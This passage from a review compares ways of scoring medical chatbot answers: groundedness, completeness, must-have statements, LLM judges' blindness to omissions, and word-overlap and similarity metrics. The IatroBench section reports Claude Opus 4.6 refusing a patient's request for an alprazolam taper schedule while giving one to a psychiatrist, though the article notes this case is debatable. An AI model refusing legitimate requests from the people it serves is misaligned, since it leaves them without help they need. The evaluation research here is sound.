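| Answers that covered every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The first two rows differ for GPT-4o because one false statement is enough to fail a whole answer. The answers contained about 20 checkable statements on average, so an answer with one error would still have about 95% of its statements right. Similarly, an answer can have a groundedness score of 0.95 even if the dose it gives is the one claim in 20 that its source doesn't support.

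Most of these changes are small, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true, so the results are weak evidence that retrieval does harm. But they do count against the assumption that giving a model medical sources automatically makes its answers more accurate or complete. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle irrelevant passages better.

Much of the problem may also be fixable. Kim and colleagues trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and had the model draft an answer to use as the search query. With both changes, Llama's accuracy on one multiple-choice test was 12 percentage points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o improved by 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest tests but did not improve on three others, where it already scored well. The researchers did not repeat the experts' review of free-text answers with the improved system,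 so it is less clear how much patients would benefit.

The relevance of the cited passage mattered more for Llama, the weaker model, than for GPT-4o. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. A passage that supported none of the must-have statements could count as irrelevant even if it supported the statement that cited it, so these figures don't quite compare grounded statements with ungrounded ones.

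### A faithfulness score of 0.995

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) got much higher scores with a narrower collection of sources in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*. Their system answers questions using 300 guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. It is meant for health professionals, but its results show what a groundedness score leaves out.

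The researchers prepared 70 questions with answers from the guidelines and gave each model the ten passages that best matched each question. GPT-4.1-Mini judged the models' answers using Ragas, which counts a claim as supported if the judge can infer it from the source. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.995 for faithfulness, compared with 0.348 when it answered without the passages.

Lewis and colleagues interpret this difference as a dramatic reduction in hallucination, which probably explains some of it. But a model that isn't given the passages may also make true statements that they don't contain, and these lower its faithfulness too. The score of 0.348 therefore doesn't mean that o4-mini hallucinated about two thirds of what it wrote.

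Seven clinicians from the UK's National Health Service also reviewed the system's answers to the 70 questions. On average, each judged 3.0 of o4-mini's answers unsafe, compared with 1.0 of GPT-4.1's. Yet GPT-4.1's faithfulness score was marginally lower, at 0.993. Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete, such as those that left out some of the criteria for cancer screening. The faithfulness score doesn't reflect omissions because it covers only the claims an answer makes, so an answer consisting of one supported sentence would score a perfect 1.

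The judge also made mistakes. It gave o4-mini its lowest score, 0.857, for an answer about thyroid tests. The guideline lists two groups, adults with suspected pituitary disease and children, followed by a separate line about when to measure an additional hormone. The judge applied this line only to children, apparently because of the indentation, so it marked a correct statement about adults as unsupported and gave the answer too low a groundedness score.

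The questions also suited the system unusually well, because each had its answer in a single guideline and the search found all the relevant material. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the system would decline questions that the guidelines do not cover, where a model has the least to base its answer on. Patients' questions often won't match a guideline so neatly, so 0.995 is a poor estimate of how grounded the system's answers to them would be.

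### Grounded answers can be false

Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that if a NICE guideline contained an error, their system would repeat it. They downloaded the guidelines on 16 July 2025, so if NICE later changed a recommendation, an answer that repeated the old one would also count as grounded until someone updated the system's copy.

A source can also be accurate but inapplicable. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o without retrieval correctly judged a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that didn't apply to the case. Checking the claim against that passage would not reveal the mistake, since the passage supports it. When someone asked about the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies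 had used 400 mg as the standard adult dose, but they were not about what is safest for the person asking.

The search can return a source on a different subject. One patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The retrieved passages were about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the character. A description copied accurately from those passages would be fully grounded.

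True statements can also be ungrounded. In the aneurysm case, two of the five sentences in the clinician's answer cite nothing in the record. One of them explains that a patient with a ruptured aorta will die without immediate repair. If each sentence counted as one claim, the answer would score at most 3/5, even though this explanation may be what the family most needed to hear.

| | True for this patient | False for this patient |
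|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | Doctors gave her antibiotics for pneumonia | A prolactin level of 28 ng/mL is abnormal |
| **The source does not support it** | A ruptured aorta needs immediate repair | She received antibiotics to prevent infection after a head injury |

A groundedness score only separates claims the source supports (top row) from claims it doesn't (bottom row). To find false claims among the supported ones, someone has to check that the source is correct, up to date and applicable to the patient. Checking the unsupported claims takes a clinician's judgement or a better source, and deleting them all would remove some useful explanations along with the errors.

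## Completeness: what did the answer leave out?

Most of the unsafe answers in Lewis and colleagues' study of NICE guidelines were incomplete, even though the guidelines supported nearly everything in them. Researchers score completeness to catch such answers, but they define it in different ways.

### Three definitions

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, list eight definitions of completeness and similar criteria from research on medical chatbots. Most of them amount to one of these:

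- The answer contains the important points of a reference answer.
- The answer deals with every question the patient asked.
- The answer leaves out nothing whose absence could harm the patient.

In one of DeLucia and colleagues' examples, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has itching all over her hands and feet and asks what to do. The chatbot calls itching common in the third trimester, suggests moisturiser, warm baths and loose clothing, and advises her to see a provider only if the symptoms are severe. This answer gets the lowest possible score because it leaves out cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition that can cause stillbirth and for which she should go to hospital for tests.

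Suppose she had also asked whether her moisturiser was safe, and a reference answer made six points: itching is common in late pregnancy, moisturiser is safe, baths can help, loose clothing can help, itchy hands and feet can be a sign of cholestasis, and she should go to hospital today. Reply 1 below makes the first four points, and Reply 2 makes only the last two.

| Definition | Reply 1: home remedies | Reply 2: go to hospital |
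|---|---|---|
| Covers the reference answer | 4 of 6 points | 2 of 6 points |
| Answers every question | Yes | No, it ignores the moisturiser |
| Has no harmful omission | No | Yes |

Only the harm definition favours the reply that could save the baby. But almost any short answer has an omission that could conceivably hurt someone, so raters have to decide which dangers are realistic. A chatbot could also score well by telling everyone to see a doctor today, which would be safe for most patients but useless to many.

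### Must-have statements

Another way to avoid ranking Reply 1 first is to keep the reference answer but count only its essential points. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) did this for questions that real patients asked on K Health, an online medical service. The dataset has 1,212 questions, and physicians wrote answers to 201 of them. A second group of physicians, with suggestions from GPT-4, split these answers into 1,589 statements. They classed 892 statements as "must have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and 697 as "nice to have".

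K-QA has two scores:

comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the answer conveys ÷ all must-have statements

hallucination rate = number of statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

GPT-4 labels each statement as following from the chatbot's answer, contradicting it, or neither. Three physicians also labeled 402 statements, and pairs of them agreed 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4's labels matched the physicians' majority label 83.0% of the time.

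For the antibiotics case, the reference might contain four statements:

| Statement | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Her oxygen was low | Missing | Missing |
| She was developing pneumonia | Conveyed | Missing |
| The antibiotics treated the pneumonia | Conveyed | Contradicted |
| They were therefore necessary | Conveyed | Missing |

If all four statements are must-haves, Answer A scores 3/4 for comprehensiveness and has no contradictions. Answer B scores 0/4 and has one contradiction. B implies that the antibiotics were needed, but not because of pneumonia, so a strict checker would give it no credit for the last statement. If the physicians had classed the low oxygen as nice to have, A would score 3/3. That classification seems better, since the relative can understand the treatment without knowing about the low oxygen.

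B's unsupported advice to finish the course at home affects neither score, because none of the four statements mentions it. The hallucination rate is a count, and Manes and colleagues seem to report it per 100 answers, so their lowest figure, 15.4, would correspond to about 30 contradictions across the 201 questions. An empty answer would get a perfect hallucination rate of 0, so the two scores need to be read together.

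Splitting an answer into must-have statements is harder when the answer offers alternatives. One physician recommended that diabetic patients with high blood pressure take either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two types of drug that patients should not combine. If each drug had its own must-have statement, an answer that correctly recommended one would score 1/2, and an answer that wrongly recommended both would score 2/2. The physicians therefore wrote a single statement that patients should take one or the other but not both.

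The best system in the original tests, GPT-4 with three worked examples in its prompt, conveyed 67.7% of the must-have statements, compared with 57.5% without the examples. The examples also roughly doubled the length of its answers, from 63 words to 133, but longer answers were not always more complete. Google's Bard averaged 242 words and conveyed 62.5% of the statements. The physicians' own answers averaged 89 words. These AI systems are now long out of date.

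The method's main drawback is its cost. The physicians spent about 450 hours on the 201 answers, which Manes and colleagues value at about $29,500, or nearly $150 per answer. This is affordable for a fixed set of test questions, but a chatbot in use receives new questions all day, and nobody has written must-have statements for them.

### Why omissions are hard to spot

Without such a list, the rater has to remember what the answer should have included, whereas a rater checking groundedness can look up a claim that is in the answer, such as "she received antibiotics to prevent infection". Answer A, for example, reads as a complete explanation but leaves out when the mother should see a doctor again. A rater would notice this only by thinking about what could happen next.

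Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this difficulty on clinical notes. AI scribes now draft such notes from recordings of consultations, and in three published audits omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one with a single flaw. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. A language-model judge read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note.

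The test measured how often each of eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half. The versions got 79% to 94% of pairs right for added or altered content but 50% to 63% for omissions, where guessing would get 50%.

Telling the judge to look for omissions did not help much, because it mostly made the judge flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. One version of the judge, which checked only whether the transcript supported the note, flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the clean ones. When it was also told to check whether anything important was missing, these figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%.

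Splitting the task into two steps worked better. The judge, or a separate model, first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. This replaces searching for omissions with looking up known facts. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) had already used a similar method for medical summaries, and medical annotators agreed with 80% of the method's decisions about whether a fact was missing.

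| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary versions with a numerical score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt, with more computation for reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. The eight ordinary versions answered without reasoning first, so their results may understate the model's ability. A second model family, Google's Gemini, did somewhat better on single notes but was still far better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions.

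People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, so their review was not a reliable safeguard against omissions.

Omissions are probably harder to spot in answers to patients than in clinical notes. A judge can check a note against the transcript, which contains nearly everything the note should record. When a patient asks about itching without mentioning cholestasis, the judge needs enough medical knowledge to notice if the answer leaves it out.

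### Can a judge pick out the incomplete answers?

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether language-model judges could do this for patient-facing answers. They used two sets of answers:

- MedExpert has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Five models answered each one, giving 540 answers. Clinicians marked any omissions as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, which was true of 34%.
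- From HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote for each conversation, they took 1,281 conversations in which a lay person asked a single question in English. An answer counted as incomplete if it met less than 75% of the criteria, which was true of 77%.

They tried three rubrics for completeness. The simplest was a three-point scale from the Med-PaLM evaluation, which rates whether the answer omits nothing it should include, something of little clinical significance, or something of great clinical significance. The next was a five-point scale based on harm. An answer gets 1 if it omits an emergency warning sign, 3 if it fails to explain what to do if symptoms get worse, and 4 or 5 if it has no harmful omission. The most detailed was a checklist for each question, scored by the share of items the answer met. HealthBench already had checklists. For MedExpert, the judge had to write its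 own, using the criteria for two similar HealthBench questions as a guide.

The three judge models were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training. The table gives the range of their AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Rubric | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Three-point scale, with examples | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 |
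| Five-point scale | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Five-point scale, with examples | 0.49–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Checklist | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 (circular) |

DeLucia and colleagues exclude the high figures in the bottom row because a model had also produced the HealthBench verdicts by applying the same checklists, so the judges were largely repeating the labeling procedure. The remaining AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, and OpenBioLLM's biomedical training gave it no advantage over Llama. Diekmann and colleagues had earlier reported high raw agreement between judges and people on missing content.

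Fox and colleagues' remedy of listing and then checking only works if the list is good. In the checklist row, the judges could apply a list written by physicians fairly consistently, but they did no better than chance on MedExpert, where they had to write the list themselves.

These judges were weak, and they weren't useful even for reducing the number of answers that clinicians had to read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

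### Why examples in the prompt raised F1 but not AUC

Some prompts included answers that clinicians had rated, and told the judge to search for missing information and reason in four steps. These prompts raised many of the F1 scores a lot. Recall is the share of incomplete answers that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are incomplete. The first two columns of figures below are for Llama with the five-point scale on HealthBench. The last column is for a hypothetical judge that calls every answer incomplete.

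| | Without examples | With examples | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

F1 depends on the pass mark, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge takes one point off every answer, it flags more of the incomplete ones and recall rises, but the order and the AUC stay the same. Because 77% of the HealthBench answers were incomplete, flagging more answers nearly always raised F1. The imaginary judge, which reads none of the answers, gets a higher F1 than any real judge in the study outside the circular checklist test.

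On MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini, using its own checklists, had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.34 and an AUC of 0.50, which means that it called practically every answer incomplete.

DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat in all cases, which is slightly too strong. Llama's AUC on HealthBench with the three-point scale rose from 0.53 to 0.63 when the prompt included examples. Without examples, it had probably given almost every answer the same score and so couldn't tell the answers apart. But GPT-5 Mini's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58 in the same test, and the average change across all 12 comparisons was less than 0.02.

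### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also correctly mark an answer as incomplete without identifying what the clinician found missing. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the judge's reasons with the clinician's in the 8,725 cases where both had marked an answer as incomplete. The judge had identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in only 24.6% of these cases, some of them in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. Raising extra concerns did not count against the judge, so the low figure isn't simply due to judges listing too many.

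One of these answers was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician criticized it for not warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged that it did not say when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make lifting unsafe. If a developer used the judge's comments to rewrite the answer automatically, the new version would still lack the warning the clinician wanted.

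But the judge's complaints in this example seem reasonable, and pre-eclampsia is a significant omission. The study treats the clinician's list as correct, so it can show that the judge and the clinician differ, but not that the judge's concerns are medically unimportant.

When judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, they had most often flagged the absence of something the clinician considered optional. This error accounted for 50% to 81% of false alarms, depending on the rubric, and was most common with checklists. Judges also flagged missing detail that only a specialist would need, and examples in the prompt made this worse. With the three-point scale, adding examples raised this error's share of false alarms from 15.4% to 34.4%.

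In 49% to 77% of the cases where a judge wrongly passed an answer, it had not detected the omission at all. In other cases it detected the omission but rated it unimportant, or accepted a general "consult your doctor" in place of specific warnings. With the three-point scale, giving judges examples reduced the share of wrongly passed answers with undetected omissions from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share with omissions that were detected and underrated rose by 27.3 percentage points. The examples seem to have helped judges detect omissions but not assess their importance.

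### Problems with the labels

The HealthBench half of the study is weaker than it looks because its "clinician" verdicts came from a model. Physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians fairly well on this task, with an F1 of 0.79 in the original HealthBench work, but its mistakes would lower the AUC of even a perfect judge.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers that HealthBench supplies as "ideal". If 77% of these are incomplete, either they are far from ideal or the 75% cut-off is too strict. Many of the criteria may describe points that a good answer doesn't need. The appendix also gives different cut-offs from the main text. In the appendix, an answer is complete only if it meets every criterion or, for MedExpert, has no omissions of any kind.

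The judges did worse on MedExpert, which is the better test because clinicians judged the omissions themselves. Its labels have limits too, since most answers were read only once, by one clinician. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical experts to decide who was right in 124 sections of MedExpert answers where GPT-5 disagreed with the original labels about factual errors. The experts found errors in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original clinicians had not.

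That result is about false statements. Cecil and Freedman don't present it as an audit of the dataset, because their definition of error was broader than MedExpert's. The experts also read GPT-5's comments before their final decision and may have been too easily persuaded. But in Cecil and Freedman's own dataset, a typical first reader found only about a fifth of the errors that later review confirmed. If readers miss that many false statements, they probably miss some omissions too. Some of the "false alarms" that DeLucia and colleagues counted could be real omissions that the clinician overlooked.

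The study also lacks a human baseline. An AUC of 0.56 is poor, but we don't know how well a second clinician would have predicted the first one's labels. If clinicians often disagree about what an answer needs, no judge could closely match one clinician's labels.

The comparison of reasons depends on GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the three judges. To guide it, two of the researchers labelled ten examples of each type of shared verdict. That is not many for judging whether two medical concerns are the same. The 24.6% figure is best read as a rough estimate.

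### Newer judges and the wording of the rubric

The newest of the three judges, GPT-5 Mini, came out in August 2025, and the other two date from 2024. Stronger models might do better, though *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used two later models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, and they often disagreed about whether an answer had any harmful omissions.

IatroBench has 60 scenarios, and in most of them a model's safety training conflicts with what a clinician would advise. In one, a patient has taken a high daily dose of the sedative alprazolam (Xanax) for three years. Their psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, their GP won't prescribe the drug, and they have ten days of pills left. They know that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and ask for a schedule for reducing the dose.

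Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five of its graded answers. It warned against stopping the medication suddenly, listed symptoms that need emergency care and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist made the same request, it provided one.

Both judges scored how much harm the omissions in each answer could do, from 0 to 4. Opus, which was judging its own answers, first graded each answer against a list of six to eight essential actions, and it scored the refusals 2. Gemini's rubric capped the score at 1 if an answer gave the patient at least one practical way forward. A suggestion to go to the emergency department was enough, and Gemini scored the refusals 0.

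The same pattern held across the benchmark. Of 551 answers in which Opus found a harmful omission, Gemini found none in 477 (86.6%). Agreement between the two was practically no better than chance (kappa = 0.014), although their scores were within one point of each other for about 80% of the answers both had scored.

Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 answers with the rubric Gemini used and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras concludes that the rubric caused the blind spot and that a better judge using it would have the same one. The rubric is probably only part of the explanation. In a separate comparison of 351 answers, Opus still scored omission harm about half a point higher than Gemini. Under identical rubrics, Google's models gave the lowest omission scores, Anthropic's gave the highest, and OpenAI's fell in between.

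It is also debatable whether the refusals were incomplete. Gringras wrote in the reference answer that ten days is too short for a safe full reduction and that a schedule could only be an emergency stopgap. A clinician who worried more about unsupervised withdrawal than about a missed appointment might prefer the refusal. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so the judges would presumably disagree less about ordinary questions. But the harm definition of completeness matters most in cases like this one, and here only Opus, using its list of essential actions, found a harmful omission. Both physicians scored one of its refusals with Gemini's rubric and, like Gemini, gave it 0.

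## Closeness to a reference answer: word overlap, similarity of meaning and guided rating

The judges that struggled to spot incomplete answers had to work out what each answer should contain. A reference answer, written or approved by an expert, supplies this in advance. Software can then measure how close any number of other answers come to it, or a judge can compare them with it.

### Where reference answers come from

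For ArchEHR-QA, Soni and Demner-Fushman hired licensed clinicians to answer each question in about 75 words, using the hospital record. Demner-Fushman, a physician, then revised the answers, keeping about 81% of the clinicians' words, not counting very common ones.

The reference answer in the antibiotics case covers the low oxygen, the X-ray, the pneumonia and the treatment, and concludes that the antibiotics were necessary. According to the record, staff started antibiotics right away and the patient improved, but in the reference the patient improved "right away". An answer that repeated this error would match the reference slightly better than one that got the timing right.

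Other datasets get their reference answers elsewhere. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) took questions about skin problems from an online forum and added two dermatologists' answers to the existing replies. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, takes half of its free-text questions from LiveQA, a 2017 competition whose organisers collected answers by hand from trusted health information sources.

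### Counting shared words

ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summaries, counts the words or phrases that an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the same number divided by the length of the answer. Their F1 simplifies to:

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

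If the reference in the antibiotics case were just the eight words "She was given IV antibiotics to treat pneumonia", Answer A would share "she", "was", "IV", "antibiotics" and "pneumonia" with it. Answer B would share "she", "was", "given", "IV", "antibiotics" and "to".

| | Answer A (21 words) | Answer B (22 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 5 | 6 |
| Recall | 5/8, or 0.63 | 6/8, or 0.75 |
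| Precision | 5/21, or 0.24 | 6/22, or 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Answer B scores higher, although it gives the wrong reason for the treatment. It gains as much from "to" as Answer A does from "pneumonia". The gap is wider with two other versions of ROUGE because B's first six words are identical to the reference's. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

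BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, uses precision only. It takes the shares of the answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. Answers shorter than the reference get a penalty. For Answer B the shares are 6/22, 5/21, 4/20 and 3/19, so its BLEU is about 0.21. Answer A has no run of three words in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0 unless the software corrects for this.

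### Comparing meanings

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding that depends on the surrounding text, so "cold" gets different numbers in "she has a cold" and "her hands are cold". Software then compares every token in the answer with every token in the reference and keeps the best match for each:

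recall = average, over the tokens in the reference, of the best match in the answer

precision = average, over the tokens in the answer, of the best match in the reference

BERTScore is usually the F1 of these two. "Gave" now gets most of the credit for matching "given". Because even unrelated texts can get high raw scores, researchers often rescale them:

rescaled score = (raw score − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

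Here *b* is the typical score for unrelated texts. If *b* is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image captioning systems, none of which was medical advice, and found that it agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures did.

AlignScore, from 2023, measures whether the answer follows from the reference. Its model was trained on tasks such as entailment, or deciding whether one statement follows from another. The model scores each sentence of the answer against passages of the reference, and the final score is the average of each sentence's best score. It doesn't check whether the answer includes everything in the reference. "She improved" follows from the clinician's answer in the antibiotics case, so an answer consisting of those two words could score close to 1.

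ArchEHR-QA averages these measures with two others. MEDCON compares the medical concepts in the two texts, and SARI, from research on text simplification, scores the words that a system keeps, adds and deletes. The organisers kept all six for the 2026 edition, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*.

### A missing "not" and a wrong dose

Suppose a reference tells an adult: "Do not take more than 1000 mg of paracetamol at one time." Here is how ROUGE-1 would score three constructed answers:

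| Answer | What changed | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do take more than 1000 mg of paracetamol at one time." | The "not" is missing | 0.96 |
| "Do not take more than 4000 mg of paracetamol at one time." | The dose is four times too high | 0.92 |
| "Two 500 mg tablets is the most you should have in a single dose." | Only the wording | 0.08 |

The two dangerous answers get nearly full marks, while the safe one shares only "mg" with the reference.

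BERTScore should do better on the third answer, since "the most you should have" is close in meaning to "do not take more than". But it is still an average over tokens. If "4000" had a similarity of 0.8 to "1000" and the other 11 words matched perfectly, the raw score for the second answer would be 11.8 ÷ 12, or 0.98. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an experiment by Leung and colleagues in which BERTScore and a similar measure gave high scores to pairs of sentences that differed by a negation. The experiment used only 20 pairs, but the result is what we would expect from averaging over tokens.

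*ReEvalMed* (2025) tested such measures on medical reports and found a similar trade-off. BLEU and ROUGE-L often penalised harmless changes of style. BERTScore was less affected by these changes but didn't penalise clinically significant errors enough. AlignScore, which measures entailment, was the most sensitive to significant errors.

### Ranking 28 systems

A measure that misjudges many individual answers might still show which system is better on average. Soni and Demner-Fushman tested this with 28 systems' answers to 100 hospital cases. Twenty-four of the systems were entries to the 2025 shared task, and four were the researchers' own baselines.

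Three medical students from a pool of 26 rated each of the 2,800 answers. They judged whether it answered the patient's question, whether it used the evidence in the record, and whether it used general medical knowledge, giving 25,200 judgements in all. A physician reviewed each student's ratings of their first five answers and corrected obvious misunderstandings of the rubric, but left differences of opinion alone.

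The researchers turned these labels into points and ranked the systems in two ways. One method added up the three students' points. The other used MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely true label. They then used Kendall's tau to compare both rankings with the ranking from each automatic measure. The ends of each range below come from the two methods.

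| What the students judged | Measure | Text it compares answers with | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Answers the question | ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.41 to 0.44 |
| Answers the question | AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Answers the question | BLEU | Record | −0.39 to −0.38 |
| Answers the question | SARI | Record | −0.43 to −0.40 |
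| Uses the evidence | SARI | Record | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Uses the evidence | BLEU | Record | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Uses medical knowledge | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 |

"Record" here means the stand-in reference built from the hospital record and the question.

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau) ÷ 2. A tau of 0.56 therefore means that BERTScore ranked 78% of pairs in the same order as the students. With 28 systems there are 378 pairs, so about 295 were in the same order and 83 were reversed. This level of agreement is useful, but the abstract somewhat overstates it by saying that automated rankings "closely matched" human ratings. BERTScore was also the best of many measures on this criterion, so it would probably do a little worse on a new set of systems.

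The negative values mean that systems whose answers most resembled the record tended to answer the question worse. This fits the students' complaint about answers that merely reworded the record. One system, M23 in the preprint, had the highest average similarity of all 28 when its answers were compared with the record (51.7%) and the lowest when they were compared with the clinicians' answers (15.4%). Its AlignScore was 91.2% against the record and 9.2% against the clinicians' answers. It probably copied sentences from the record almost word for word.

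When the students judged use of evidence, resembling the record became an advantage. SARI agreed with their judgments more closely than the F1 score for citations, whose tau was 0.33 to 0.39. Soni and Demner-Fushman attribute this to the fact that nearly all the systems chose their citations in a separate step, so the citation score mostly reflects that step rather than how the answer uses the evidence. The students' criterion also favoured copying, because an answer earned a "yes" if the record supported at least one statement and contradicted none.

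### Why ranking systems is easier than judging one answer

Suppose one system deserves 3 points more than another on a 100-point scale, and every individual score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single question, the better system would get the higher score only about 58% of the time. But the errors largely cancel out over 100 questions, and the better system would have the higher average about 98% of the time. (This assumes independent, normally distributed errors.)

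The same thing happened with the human ratings. On the criterion of answering the question, two students gave an answer the same label only 58.1% of the time. Yet using one student's label per answer instead of all three hardly changed the ranking of the systems (tau = 0.96).

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, so comparing more answers with the record would only have made the wrong ranking more certain. Even a system that ranks first on average could tell a patient to take 4,000 mg of paracetamol at once. Soni and Demner-Fushman therefore recommend using automatic measures to compare systems and notice when an update makes one worse, with experts still reviewing ambiguous or high-risk answers.

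### Letting a judge read the reference

A language-model judge can use the reference as a guide to what matters instead of counting matches. In HealMed, GPT-5.5 receives the question, the reference and the answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 5 on two criteria that depend on the reference:

| Score | Completeness | Deviation from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Contains everything essential, though it may leave out details that the question doesn't require | Consistent with the reference, and anything extra is medically appropriate |
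| 3 | Partly correct, but leaves out some useful information | Some extra or imprecise content, but still usable |
| 1 | Misses the central point or doesn't answer | Contradicts the reference or gives clearly wrong guidance |

The judge also scores agreement with clinical consensus, clinical appropriateness and potential harm without relying on the reference.

The judge is prompted to ignore similarity of wording, length and structure. A short answer can get full marks if it gets the core point right, and correct, relevant additions shouldn't lower the score just because the reference lacks them. Omitting a warning sign or contraindication that the reference mentions should lower the completeness score.

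By this rubric, Answer A should get 5 for both criteria against the clinician's answer, since the relative doesn't need the detail about low oxygen. Answer B, which ROUGE-1 scored higher, contradicts the reason for the treatment and should get 1 or 2 for deviation.

Judges don't always follow such instructions, however. The HealMed team had medical experts score 45 answers in each of three languages and compared their scores with the judge's. These are the averages for closeness to the reference:

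| Language | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.24 | 3.62 |
| Japanese | 4.76 | 3.71 |
| Thai | 3.64 | 3.62 |

In Chinese and Japanese, the judge differed from the experts more on this criterion than on any other. In one case, someone asked about the pros and cons of different DNA and RNA sequencing technologies, and the answer covered general points such as speed and cost. The Japanese expert gave it 5 for closeness and the judge gave it 4, apparently because it didn't compare specific platforms. This seems to be the kind of deduction for missing detail that the prompt was meant to prevent. But the judge's averages are nearly the same in all three languages, while the experts' vary by more than a point, so lenient experts may explain some of the gap.

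*HealMed* also reports evidence that wording still affects the judge. When experts corrected the machine-translated questions and references, the models' scores fell in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though never by more than about 0.15 points. The team suspects that the judge favours the literal phrasing of machine translation. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged free-text exam answers with access to the reference answers. It agreed fairly well with medical experts (kappa = 0.649), but it relied more than they did on surface overlap with the reference and often failed to notice when an answer was off target.

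### Which measures track experts

Yim and colleagues compared word overlap, BERTScore and reference-guided judges on the same answers. For the skin questions and a set about wounds, three language models wrote the answers and practising doctors rated them. The judges received the doctors' reference answers. For LiveQA, they reused the original 2017 answers and ratings. The table gives each measure's average correlation with the experts' overall ratings in English, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

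| Measure | Skin | LiveQA | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| BLEU (a version for several references) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
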